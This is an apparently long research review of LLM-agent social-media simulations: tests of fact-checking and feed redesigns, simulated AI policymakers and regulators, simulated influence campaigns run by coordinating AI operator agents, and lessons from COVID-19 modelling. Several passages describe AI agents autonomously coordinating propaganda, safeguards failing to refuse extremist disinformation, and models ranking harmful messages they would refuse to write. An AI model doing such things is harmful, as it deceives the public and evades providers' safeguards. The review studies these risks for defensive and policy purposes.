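| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 349 (2.5%) | 0 (0%) | 12 (0.1%) |

Third-party checking increased engagement with false posts for all three models, because engagement of every kind rose sharply. With Claude, total engagement rose twelvefold even though the checker caught no false posts, so something other than the checking must have changed the agents' behaviour. It may have been the prompt, which told agents to pay more attention to possible misinformation when fact-checking was switched on. Because the runs differed in both the policy and the agents' instructions, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the policy.

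### Redesigning the feed

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested six redesigns of a simulated social media platform. Their 500 agents, with personas based on an American election survey, could post, repost and follow one another. Each agent saw five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from accounts it didn't follow. The researchers ran the basic platform and each redesign five times.

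On the basic platform, about 92% of follower links between partisans stayed within one party, and a tenth of the users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users also had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). No redesign improved all three:

- Showing the posts from strangers in chronological order reduced the average following of the most popular user from 203 to 56, but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence.
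- Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link and lowered the share of links within a party to about 87%, but concentrated attention slightly more.
- Showing more posts from political opponents changed little, as did hiding users' biographies or the counts of followers and reposts.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems come more from the basic structure of social media than from its algorithms, since reposts determine whom people discover and follow. But their basic platform already favoured popular posts, and removing that preference sharply reduced inequality. This result suggests that the algorithm matters a great deal, at least for inequality.

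The simulation also leaves out an important drawback of chronological feeds, which often reduced people's activity in earlier research that the paper cites. The simulated users posted and reposted as much as before, because the program chose who acted at each step and gave them no way to lose interest and leave.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* makes a more direct comparison with people. It ran 13,835 agents on OASIS and tried to increase their engagement with reliable news. In the control group, 1.1% of their likes, comments, reposts and follows involved news accounts. Adding two news posts to each feed of 40 raised this to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12%. Placing two at or near the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%.

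The study compared the first two results with a field experiment on YouTube, where each percentage point of news added to the feed raised the share of news in what people watched by 1.36 points. The corresponding gains in engagement in the simulation were 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. Agents that chose posts at random would have gained exactly 1 point, so the result with four posts is closer to random choice than to the human result.

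There is no human result to compare with the much larger effect of placing news at the top, and the study advises caution about it. In the control group, 70% of engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but a language model receives the whole feed as one long text and may favour the beginning for different reasons.

### Field evidence on fact-checks

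The best field evidence comes from Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly once users who usually disagree have rated it helpful.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied 6,757 posts that received a note in 2023. They compared each post with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, chosen to match its history before its note appeared. Notes reduced subsequent reposts by 46.1%, but reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6%. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a different method and data up to June 2024, and found reductions of 61.2% after the note appeared and 14.9% overall.

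The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. The published version of *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* compares them over the same months of 2023, for which the other team's estimates ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%. The evidence was less settled a year earlier. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one team had reported a 61% reduction in one analysis and no effect on engagement in another.

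Notes have so little effect overall because they appear late. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but on average posts took only 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. The team calculated that notes would have prevented 52.3% of reposts if they had all appeared two hours after the post.

Most misleading posts also never get a note. According to *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever display one. If a displayed note cut a post's reposts by 14.9%, and all posts were equally popular, notes would prevent about 2% of reposts across all posts with proposed notes. In simulations by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, interventions were likewise far less effective when only a fifth of the false stories triggered any action.

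Simulation and field evidence also roughly agree on how much small changes in individual behaviour reduce total sharing. In X's randomised test, notes made individual users 25–34% less likely to like or repost a post, and Slaughter and colleagues estimated that notes reduced total later reposts by 46.1%. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model, cutting individual sharing by 20% reduced total posts by 40%, and cutting it by 40% reduced them by 56%. The comparison is loose because the simulated change applied to whole stories from the beginning, and because notes also lead some users to delete their posts.

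The shape of the cascades is harder to reproduce. Under simple contagion, if notes reduced all sharing equally, cascades of a given size would have the same mix of shapes with or without notes. Slaughter and colleagues found that noted posts spread in shorter chains than comparison posts that grew by the same amount, though they were just as broad. Notes therefore seem to discourage some kinds of sharing more than others, perhaps because the poster's own followers take less notice of them than people further along the chain do.

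Evidence on preventive measures is less encouraging. Bak-Coleman and colleagues based their 10% and 20% reductions on experiments in which accuracy prompts made people better at telling true from false. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies that used advertisements to show 967,640 Twitter users either a video about emotional manipulation or a control video. Neither study detected an effect on sharing. An advertisement seen once may be weaker than a prompt at the moment of sharing, but the null results are good reason for modellers to include zero among the possible effects.

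*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that, in surveys, warning labels on misleading AI-generated images reduced both belief in the images and people's stated willingness to share them. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI did not necessarily affect sharing, so a simulation should treat the two kinds of label separately.

If people generally behave as they do on X, some simulations get even the direction of an intervention's effect wrong. Community Notes reduced likes, replies, views and reposts on X. In MOSAIC, however, third-party fact-checking increased engagement with false posts, and in the Bluesky replay, warning labels made some hateful posts spread further. Both are LLM simulations, and their prompts may have produced these effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not get the direction wrong because they specified that a nudge reduces sharing.

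### When people and platforms adapt

In all of these simulations, no one changes their behaviour to offset the intervention. A banned operator never opens another account, and a corrected author never posts more to compensate. More generally, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new rules.

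Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, measured whether users change how they post after being corrected. They studied 19,854 accounts, comparing those that had a note appear on one of their posts with those that had a note proposed on a similar post but never shown, over the four weeks before and after. On average, corrected accounts posted neither more nor less. But the quarter that had posted the most misleading content beforehand increased their posting by 10.2% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%), and there was weaker evidence of an 8.3% increase in their misleading posts.

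An increase of that size could cancel the benefit of the notes for those accounts. Suppose a note prevents 14.9% of a post's reposts and the extra misleading posts spread as well as the old ones. Total reposts of an account's misleading posts would then fall only if the posts with notes would otherwise have received more than about half of those reposts. A simulation with a fixed posting rate would predict a reduction in every case. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) reports that these accounts also keep their followers.

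A deliberate campaign would probably adapt more than ordinary users do. If a platform removed accounts after three false stories, an operator could use each account twice and then discard it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted reposts as strikes so that large accounts could not safely amplify disposable ones, but they did not simulate replacement accounts. An operator could also easily reword messages, which was enough in the Telegram study to defeat a detector that searched for identical text.

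Platforms adapt to regulation too. The European Commission says the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation became a benchmark for compliance with its Digital Services Act in July 2025. Yet major platforms scaled back their fact-checking commitments under the code, Agence Europe reports. LinkedIn called the measures disproportionate to its risks, and TikTok was prepared to adopt some of them only if similar services did too. TikTok's condition works like a threshold in a contagion model. If every platform waits for the others, none acts, even if all are willing to act together.

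Meta has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, although an 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement with false information. Indicator reports that viral hoaxes have since made a comeback. A simulation built on the assumption that the programme would continue could have been wrong about how much misinformation people now see, even if it estimated the programme's effect perfectly.

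### Language models as policymakers

Language-model agents could in principle represent these responses, because they can read a new rule and decide how to react. The clearest example is *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026), in which GPT-5 nano played the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week it received the latest case numbers and a few memories of earlier weeks, forecast the next week's cases, and chose how far to restrict businesses, from 0% to 100%. A standard epidemic model then calculated the following week's infections.

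The simulated mayor tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell. The previous week's restrictions were the best predictor of the next decision. Adding a paragraph that explained how infections, restrictions and public caution affect one another made the mayor act earlier and reduced cases over the year by about a third. In the version where the public did not react to the disease on its own, averaging the decisions of ten mayors increased cases by about a third without this paragraph and halved them with it.

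Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan call the mayor's reactions human-like but did not compare them with real officials' decisions. The mayor's prompt included an instruction to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions, which explains some of the pattern. The mayor also had accurate case counts and faced no lawsuits, lobbyists or elections. If one paragraph can change the number of infections by a third, a modeller predicting a government's response must know what its officials understand and believe.

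Related projects aim instead to work out what policymakers should do. The agents in *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) use real infection and travel data to recommend policies for several regions, and *EpiWorld* (2026) lets an agent test its proposals in a learned model of an epidemic. An agent that gives excellent advice may still be poor at predicting what a government will do.

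*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the institutions around AI. Language models made monthly decisions for six AI companies, four types of funder and a regulator, while consumers and the media followed fixed rules. Companies divided their budgets between research, safety and product development. The regulator saw only public information, such as test scores and reported incidents, and could respond with increasingly severe measures. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later.

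In the main experiment, the researchers studied what happens when the organisations that test AI models keep their questions secret, which should make it harder for companies to train for the test. They measured the gap between a model's score and how well it served the consumers who needed the tested abilities. Secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three. On a test of clinical reasoning, for example, the secret version gave more weight to general reasoning and less to medical knowledge. Companies had invested more in reasoning, so their scores rose although their models were no more useful to clinicians.

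This experiment shows why assuming fixed behaviour can mislead. When Dave and colleagues applied the secret scoring to the companies' abilities at the start of the simulation, they got the wrong direction for three tests. The correct pattern appeared only after the companies had spent months investing in whatever the tests rewarded. Companies that followed simple rules instead of a language model produced the same direction on 12 of the 13 tests, so the result depends more on the simulation's incentives than on the language model's reasoning. But the researchers chose the abilities that each test measures and most of the consumers' needs, and they present the results as hypotheses about real markets.

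### Evidence for a simulated regulator

Neither the simulated mayor nor the simulated AI regulator has passed a test against real decisions. Dave and colleagues checked whether their result held when they changed the language model and scoring, but acknowledge that there is no real counterfactual to compare it with. Evidence about regulators is also much scarcer than evidence about users. Chuai and colleagues could study thousands of corrected accounts, but a study of European regulation would have only one Digital Services Act and a handful of very large platforms to examine.

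A modeller who calibrated simulated platforms on the companies' own reports would probably overestimate how much platforms do in response to a rule. *Accountability in name only* (2026) compared platforms' reports under the European code with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. The platforms described extensive efforts against disinformation, but the fact-checkers had little influence and little idea how platforms used their work.

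A better test would give a simulated regulator only the information that a real one had at the time, and compare the two regulators' decisions across many cases that arose after the language model's training ended. Weekly decisions by local officials would provide far more cases than national laws do. For platforms, researchers could record a simulation's predictions before a new rule takes effect, then compare them with which companies comply, which do the minimum and which withdraw. Until such tests exist, a modeller can test each proposed rule against several plausible responses, including evasion, and prefer rules that still work when the response is unfavourable.

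## Simulated populations as testbeds for influence campaigns

To find out whether a rule still works when people try to evade it, a modeller has to simulate those people. Several research teams have therefore added hostile operators to simulated platforms and measured how far different campaigns shifted the simulated public's opinions. Platforms can use the results to decide which campaigns to prepare for, but operators can also use them to choose the most effective campaign to run.

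### How simulated operators coordinate

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025), a study led from the University of Southern California and the University of Naples, simulated 50 agents on a platform modelled on X. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that nobody else knew at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's views.

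The researchers varied what the operators knew about one another. Some groups knew only their goal, some also knew who their teammates were, and some also planned together at regular intervals. They ran each version three times.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reshares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of links among operators (maximum 1) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
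| Similarity of operators' posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators reshared (maximum 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reshares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that operators who knew their teammates coordinated nearly as much as those who planned together. But much of this coordination also occurred among operators who knew only the goal. Fellow operators' posts made up 82% of their reshares, compared with about 18% if they had chosen accounts at random.

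Instructions in the prompt could also explain the increase. Orlando and colleagues write that no group received explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in their appendix they describe the prompt for known teammates as adding explicit instructions for coordination. Some of the agents may have been following those instructions, a flaw that the PIMMUR audit found in about half of published studies. Testing a version that gave agents only their teammates' names would settle the question.

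Joint planning increased ordinary users' reshares by more than half compared with a shared goal alone, but it did not attract more comments per post or a more diverse audience. The small population also limited what the experiment could detect, since ten operators can form only 90 links and most of those already existed. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and found consistent results.

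The findings about operators are more credible than those about their audience. A real AI operator would also be a language-model agent, so a simulated one doesn't need to resemble a person. The simulated ordinary users do need to resemble people, but the researchers did not compare their reactions with those of real users. The researchers also note that using the hashtag did not necessarily mean supporting the campaign.

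### Comparing a campaign with no campaign

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in opinion on a much larger platform, built on OASIS. Its main experiments used 13 matched pairs of runs, with 10,000 simulated civilians in each run. Both runs in a pair had the same civilians and rules, but one added 1,000 operators. The campaign's effect is the difference between the two runs' changes in average opinion.

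On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant. The team also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but only to show that the system works at that scale.

The size of these effects depends heavily on a formula the researchers wrote. Whenever a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates the post's persuasiveness and direction, and its own confidence in that judgement. The program multiplies these ratings by several other numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source and an update rate set in advance for each topic. Doubling the update rate would roughly double the campaign's effect, at least until opinions approached the ends of the scale. The larger effect on trust in institutions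 therefore doesn't show that real people's trust in institutions is easier to change than their opinion of Russia.

Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion or how well a campaign would work. The language model Gemma 4 both wrote and rated the posts, and the researchers have not yet calibrated its ratings against human judgements. Comparing matched runs can't correct for an unrealistic response to the campaign itself.

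The system's detailed records are more informative than its totals. About 90% of the exposures that the program evaluated changed a civilian's trust in institutions, compared with 34% for trust in Russia and 29% for views on eating insects. A researcher can trace each change to a particular post and check whether the rating was reasonable.

### Reach and persuasion

A campaign can reach nearly everyone without persuading them. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, measured reach and belief separately among 1,000 agents. Reach was the share of ordinary agents who read at least one operator message. To measure belief, they had a language model play each agent the campaign reached and answer five questions, once before exposure and four times during the run.

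One campaign that amplified an already popular narrative typically reached more than 80% of ordinary agents, even when operators controlled only 4% of accounts. But agreement with the narrative also rose in runs without operators, and the campaign added little to that increase. Another campaign with similar reach reversed the trend in opinion. Judged by reach alone, the two campaigns would have seemed about equally dangerous.

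The study can't show which type of campaign is more persuasive, because each type dealt with a different topic. Its main measure of belief change can also miss changes in agreement, because the researchers rescaled each agent's five answers before comparing them. An agent whose agreement doubled on every question would appear unchanged. The researchers also plotted average agreement, which avoids this problem.

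Campaigns with more accounts often reach more people, which makes it hard to tell whether the number of accounts matters in itself. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, held exposure constant. In a preregistered experiment with 448 runs, each of 12 ordinary agents saw one hostile post in every round after the first, and these posts came from either a single account or a group of four. On a stance scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points more than one did with the smaller language models, and 0.040 points less with the larger ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

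The simulation therefore showed no reliable sign of the reinforcement from several sources that drives complex contagion. Agents may be less sensitive than people to how many others hold a view, but Usman and Williamson had no human comparison and make no claim about people.

### Whether simulators help attackers

The argument that these tools would help a real influence campaign rests on three premises:

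1. The simulator ranks messages in the right order for real people.
2. Choosing the right message is what limits campaigns.
3. Testing messages on real people is more expensive or riskier.

Some evidence suggests that language models can rank messages. GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments correlated strongly with the real effects, though less so in megastudies. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined misuse by testing whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set.

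An attacker can benefit from predictions that are too inaccurate for a defender. Suppose the true effects of 20 messages are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. Choosing a message at random gives an average effect of 3 points. If a simulator's predictions have a correlation of only 0.4 with the true effects, choosing the message it ranks highest gives about 3.75 points, while a perfect ranking would give 4.9. Bickley says GPT-4 overestimated effects by roughly a factor of two. Doubling every prediction wouldn't change which message the attacker chooses, but it would double a regulator's estimate of the harm.

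The evidence is weaker for individuals and whole campaigns. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested how well agents predicted Serbian participants' reactions to social media posts. The agents scored 0.29 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study warns that even modest accuracy could matter when someone can cheaply deploy thousands of agents. That is true if their errors are independent, but agents that use the same language model tend to share errors.

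None of these tests shows that a simulator can rank campaigns that spread through a network. Even measuring the outcome can be difficult. In exploratory work, Usman and Williamson had two language models judge agents' final positions on misinformation. The judges agreed on only 43.6% of the labels and disagreed about the direction of the effects, so the researchers declined to rank the misinformation countermeasures they had tested.

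Message choice is also probably not what usually limits campaigns. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, discusses Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A better message would have had little effect on people who never saw it. If a campaign reaches 5% of a population and shifts those people by 3 points, the average shift across the population is 0.15 points. Improving the message so that it shifts them by 3.75 points raises the average to 0.19, while doubling the campaign's reach raises it to 0.30. A simulator could also help an operator plan for reach, but reach depends on recommendation systems that simulators represent crudely.

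The expense of real-world testing depends on who does it. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes field experiments as expensive and time-consuming, which is one reason to predict their results instead. But academic researchers need ethical approval and usually have to recruit participants. An operator who ignores those obligations can post several versions of a message and watch the response. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms, groups of coordinated AI accounts that adapt with little human supervision, to do this on a very large scale. Easier live testing would reduce an attacker's need for a simulator.

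An attacker would still find a simulator useful when live tests might expose their accounts, or when there is no time for a second attempt, as in the last days before an election. Live feedback is also limited because likes and reshares measure engagement, not belief.

Attackers and defenders will both make wrong predictions if their simulator is poor, but attackers can correct theirs with feedback from real campaigns. Outside researchers can't ethically run a propaganda campaign to check their predictions, and they often can't see what happens on the platform. Platforms, however, can test a defence on randomly chosen users, as X did with Community Notes, and use the results to correct their own simulations.

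Companies already sell simulated audiences for legitimate purposes. According to *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026), many of these products are designed for short-term marketing and design questions, run on agents whose workings are secret, and come with little rigorous calibration. There is evidently a market for predictions of how an audience will respond, but this doesn't show that influence operators use these products or that the predictions are accurate.

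### The case for defensive use

Schroeder and colleagues argue that defenders need simulations because they cannot see how a hostile swarm makes decisions. They suggest releasing AI agents into an artificial network that copies a platform's connections, posting patterns and recommender, then using the resulting data to improve detection software. They think this may be the only reliable way to observe how swarms behave. Three of them later worked on *IO Factory*.

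The USC simulation illustrates what a detector might look for. Operators' reshares overlapped much more (0.28–0.35) than ordinary users' did (0.11), and the overlap grew as the operators coordinated more closely. The researchers told Ballon that platforms should focus more on how accounts behave together than on individual posts. However, the simulated operators were not instructed to avoid detection, so a real campaign could be harder to find.

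The TeleTwin tests showed that simulated ordinary users can also make a detector look worse than it is. Researchers testing a detector should therefore place simulated operators in recorded human activity when possible.

Researchers can also use a simulation to narrow down which threats are worth studying with people. Usman and Williamson's experiment gives them a reason to separate the number of accounts from the number of exposures before concluding that coordination itself is persuasive.

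### Release, access and disclosure

Research teams differ in what they publish. Orlando and colleagues and Usman and Williamson all released their code, the former with an interactive dashboard and the latter with 59,776 simulated posts. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), which tested how changes to a discussion alter simulated opinions, withheld any component optimised for persuasion beyond the auditing software itself.

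If researchers keep their full prompts secret, outsiders can't find flaws such as steering instructions. Withholding software may also achieve little when similar tools are already public, as OASIS has been since 2024. An audience model trained and validated on real people's responses is probably more sensitive, since its accuracy would make a ranking useful. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) warns that training reduces the need for cutting-edge models, so operators with few resources could also imitate users convincingly.

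One compromise is to give approved researchers access to sensitive material without publishing it. Schroeder and colleagues propose secure research environments for this as part of an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions that would share evidence about campaigns. They also want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, with a way to correct false accusations. Modellers could then test their simulations against real cases.

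Luo and colleagues call for public reports on simulations that inform policy, covering who built them, how they were validated, who should interpret them and how they have performed in use. They argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and that the people it represents should help design it and have a formal way to contest its conclusions. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) recommends ethical review, transparency and privacy safeguards. These measures would make honest users more accountable, but covert operators would ignore them.

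Safeguards within language models could constrain some covert users, but they are incomplete. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), simulated extremists produced false claims of election fraud and calls for bank runs without triggering any refusal. Bickley suggests that protections may also need to cover ranking, optimising and targeting harmful messages. That would be difficult to enforce, because a health agency deciding which vaccine rumour to rebut first would ask a model the same question as someone deciding which rumour to spread. Providers could base access on who is asking and why, but only for models they control, and anyone can run an open-weight model privately.

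## What COVID-19 modelling teaches

Governments have already used agent-based models to help make major decisions. In early 2020, modellers had to advise them about a new virus within weeks. Researchers could later check many of the models against recorded deaths. Nobody has been able to test a simulation of AI influence as thoroughly.

### How an epidemic model works

The simplest epidemic models divide a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. Each day:

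new infections = β × I × S/N

recoveries = γ × I

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. If β is 0.4 and infections last six days on average, each early case leads to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 others. This is the basic reproduction number, R₀. As more people become immune, each case leads to fewer new ones, and infections start to fall once 1 − 1/2.4 = 58% of people have caught the virus. Many more catch it while infections are falling, and the final share, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R₀z), which gives 88% in this example.

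Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues instead used an agent-based model in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, which Imperial College London published as Report 9 on 16 March 2020. They adapted an influenza program, now called CovidSim, which uses census and other data to assign simulated people to households, schools and workplaces. The virus passes between people who meet there or in the wider community.

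They took an R₀ of 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die. If nobody did anything to slow the virus, 81% of people would catch it. In Great Britain, with a population of about 65 million, that would mean roughly 470,000 deaths. The full simulation, which gave each age group its own risk, produced 510,000. The table shows the main results for Great Britain. The suppression figures cover two years, and their ranges depend on how many intensive-care cases trigger the restrictions.

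| Scenario | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance everyone | 85,000–98,000 | About twice capacity |
| Suppression with schools and universities also closed | 8,700–39,000 | Within capacity |

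Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, and their report helped to turn British policy towards it. This conclusion was much less sensitive to error than the projected death counts were. The estimated fatality rate had a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%, and that uncertainty alone meant the projection of 510,000 deaths could have been anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000. But mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals unless the estimate of peak demand was about eight times too high.

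Many people nevertheless remembered Report 9 for the 510,000 deaths and the 2.2 million for the United States, and treated both figures as failed forecasts. Both applied only if governments and individuals did not react at all, which the report called unlikely. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* defends such figures as worst cases, calculated explicitly without interventions, but accepts that one might ask modellers to say that the worst case will never occur in practice. Report 9 may have added to the confusion by using the word "predict" for all its scenarios.

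### What happened when others ran the code

The original program was not public. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later released files in *CovidSim Report 9* that let others reproduce the report's tables. CODECHECK, an initiative that reruns published code, gave the files a certificate. Reproducing a table rules out some mistakes but doesn't show whether the assumptions were right.

Other researchers therefore examined how strongly the results depended on the inputs. They identified the 19 most influential of CovidSim's 940 parameters and varied them within plausible ranges, using about 3,000 runs for each of two suppression scenarios. In the first scenario, Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost twice as high, and some unlikely outcomes were five or six times as high. The inputs typically varied by about 20% of their average value and the number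 of deaths by 61%, so the model tripled the relative uncertainty in the first scenario. In the second, the relative uncertainty doubled.

Three parameters accounted for at least half of the variation: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before sick people isolated. The last two describe human behaviour, which is the hardest part of AI influence to model.

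Even these wide ranges did not match the recorded British deaths well, partly because the simulated epidemic took off too late. Varying the parameters shows how uncertain a model's output is if the model and scenario are right, but it can't reveal an error in either.

A good match with recorded deaths would not have shown that a model's assumptions were right. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) reports several sets of assumptions that all produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but gave very different numbers of infected or immune people. Schelling's two rules for moving counters posed the same problem, because they produced similar boards. Adding detail can make the problem worse, because each new parameter is another number to guess. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that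 more complex models add little for setting policy and are harder for policymakers to understand.

### The argument over failed forecasts

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) is the best-known criticism of epidemic forecasting. One model it discusses predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Another predicted 350,000 American deaths by the end of June 2020, when the count was about 123,000. Ioannidis and his colleagues blamed poor early data, the assumption that everyone mixes equally, undisclosed methods and groupthink, among other causes. They also objected that models counted COVID-19 deaths but left out the harm restrictions did to other medical care and the economy.

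If deaths turn out far lower than predicted, a modeller can always say that the restrictions worked. Ioannidis and colleagues feared that scientists would explain away the whole gap this way, and this is their most important objection. A projection for a world without restrictions is almost impossible to refute once governments have imposed them, so modellers need to be judged on scenarios that did occur.

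The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that one prominent and badly flawed American model did not represent the whole field, and that the Imperial models were at least transparent. He pointed out that Ioannidis had estimated in April that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season. The journal version of the critique acknowledges that forecasts by one of its authors failed too. It also lists, among the doubtful predictions, a June warning that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September, although this prediction proved correct.

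*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) argued that the forecasters and these critics were debating the wrong question. In a fat-tailed distribution, rare extreme events dominate the average. If 99 outbreaks each kill 1,000 people and another kills 10 million, the average is about 101,000, far from the toll of any single outbreak. Taleb and colleagues therefore wanted governments to prepare for the extremes instead of relying on a single number.

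Ioannidis and colleagues answered that this argument relied on historical data from 72 of the most noticed epidemics, which exaggerate how often outbreaks become disasters. They also argued that anyone who plans for the worst case of a disease should consider the worst case of the countermeasures. Both sides accepted that a forecast should give probabilities for a range of outcomes. Gelman agreed, but called such forecasts really hard.

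### Forecasting a few weeks ahead

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, launched in April 2020, collected forecasts from competing teams every week in a common format and published them before the outcome was known. By May 2022, it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 of the models on their forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. The score penalised forecasts for missing the actual number and for giving very wide ranges. One of the models was a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at the latest week's level. Nine others did no better than the baseline.

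An ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts into one, was the most accurate. Its error was 39% lower than the baseline's. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Combining forecasts helps when their errors differ. If one team predicts 800 deaths, another predicts 1,200 and the actual number is 1,050, the teams are wrong by 250 and 150, while their average is wrong by only 50. If both had predicted 800, their average would also have been wrong by 250.

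Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead had roughly three to four times as much. Exponential growth explains much of this. Report 9 assumed 6.5 days between one infection and the next. At that rate, four weeks of unchecked growth multiply infections by about 20 if R₀ is 2.0 and by 61 if it is 2.6. The higher figure is three times the lower one after four weeks, and would be 30 times the lower one after 12 weeks if people never changed their behaviour and immunity played no part.

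The forecasts were also least reliable when people most needed them. Models tended to predict too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. Cases were even harder to predict than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that while three major waves were growing, ranges meant to contain the actual number of cases 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

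Studies disagree somewhat about ensembles. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two thirds of case models did worse than assuming no change, and that ensembles were no better than other approaches. It measured percentage errors in case numbers, whereas Cramer and colleagues scored whole ranges of predicted deaths. Deaths are easier to predict because they follow cases. The evidence for ensembles is therefore strongest for forecasts of deaths a few weeks ahead.

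### Wrong assumptions and wrong models

A second project, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, produced projections for three to 12 months ahead. In most rounds, the organisers chose two uncertainties and two values for each, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Four to nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for all four combinations. Because every team used the same scenarios, differences between their results came from their models or from details the scenarios left open.

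*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses 14 rounds of projections in two stages. The researchers first compared the scenarios' assumptions with what happened, then scored the models only for the scenarios and weeks in which those assumptions had stayed close to reality. This largely answers the objection that modellers can always blame a wrong projection on the scenario.

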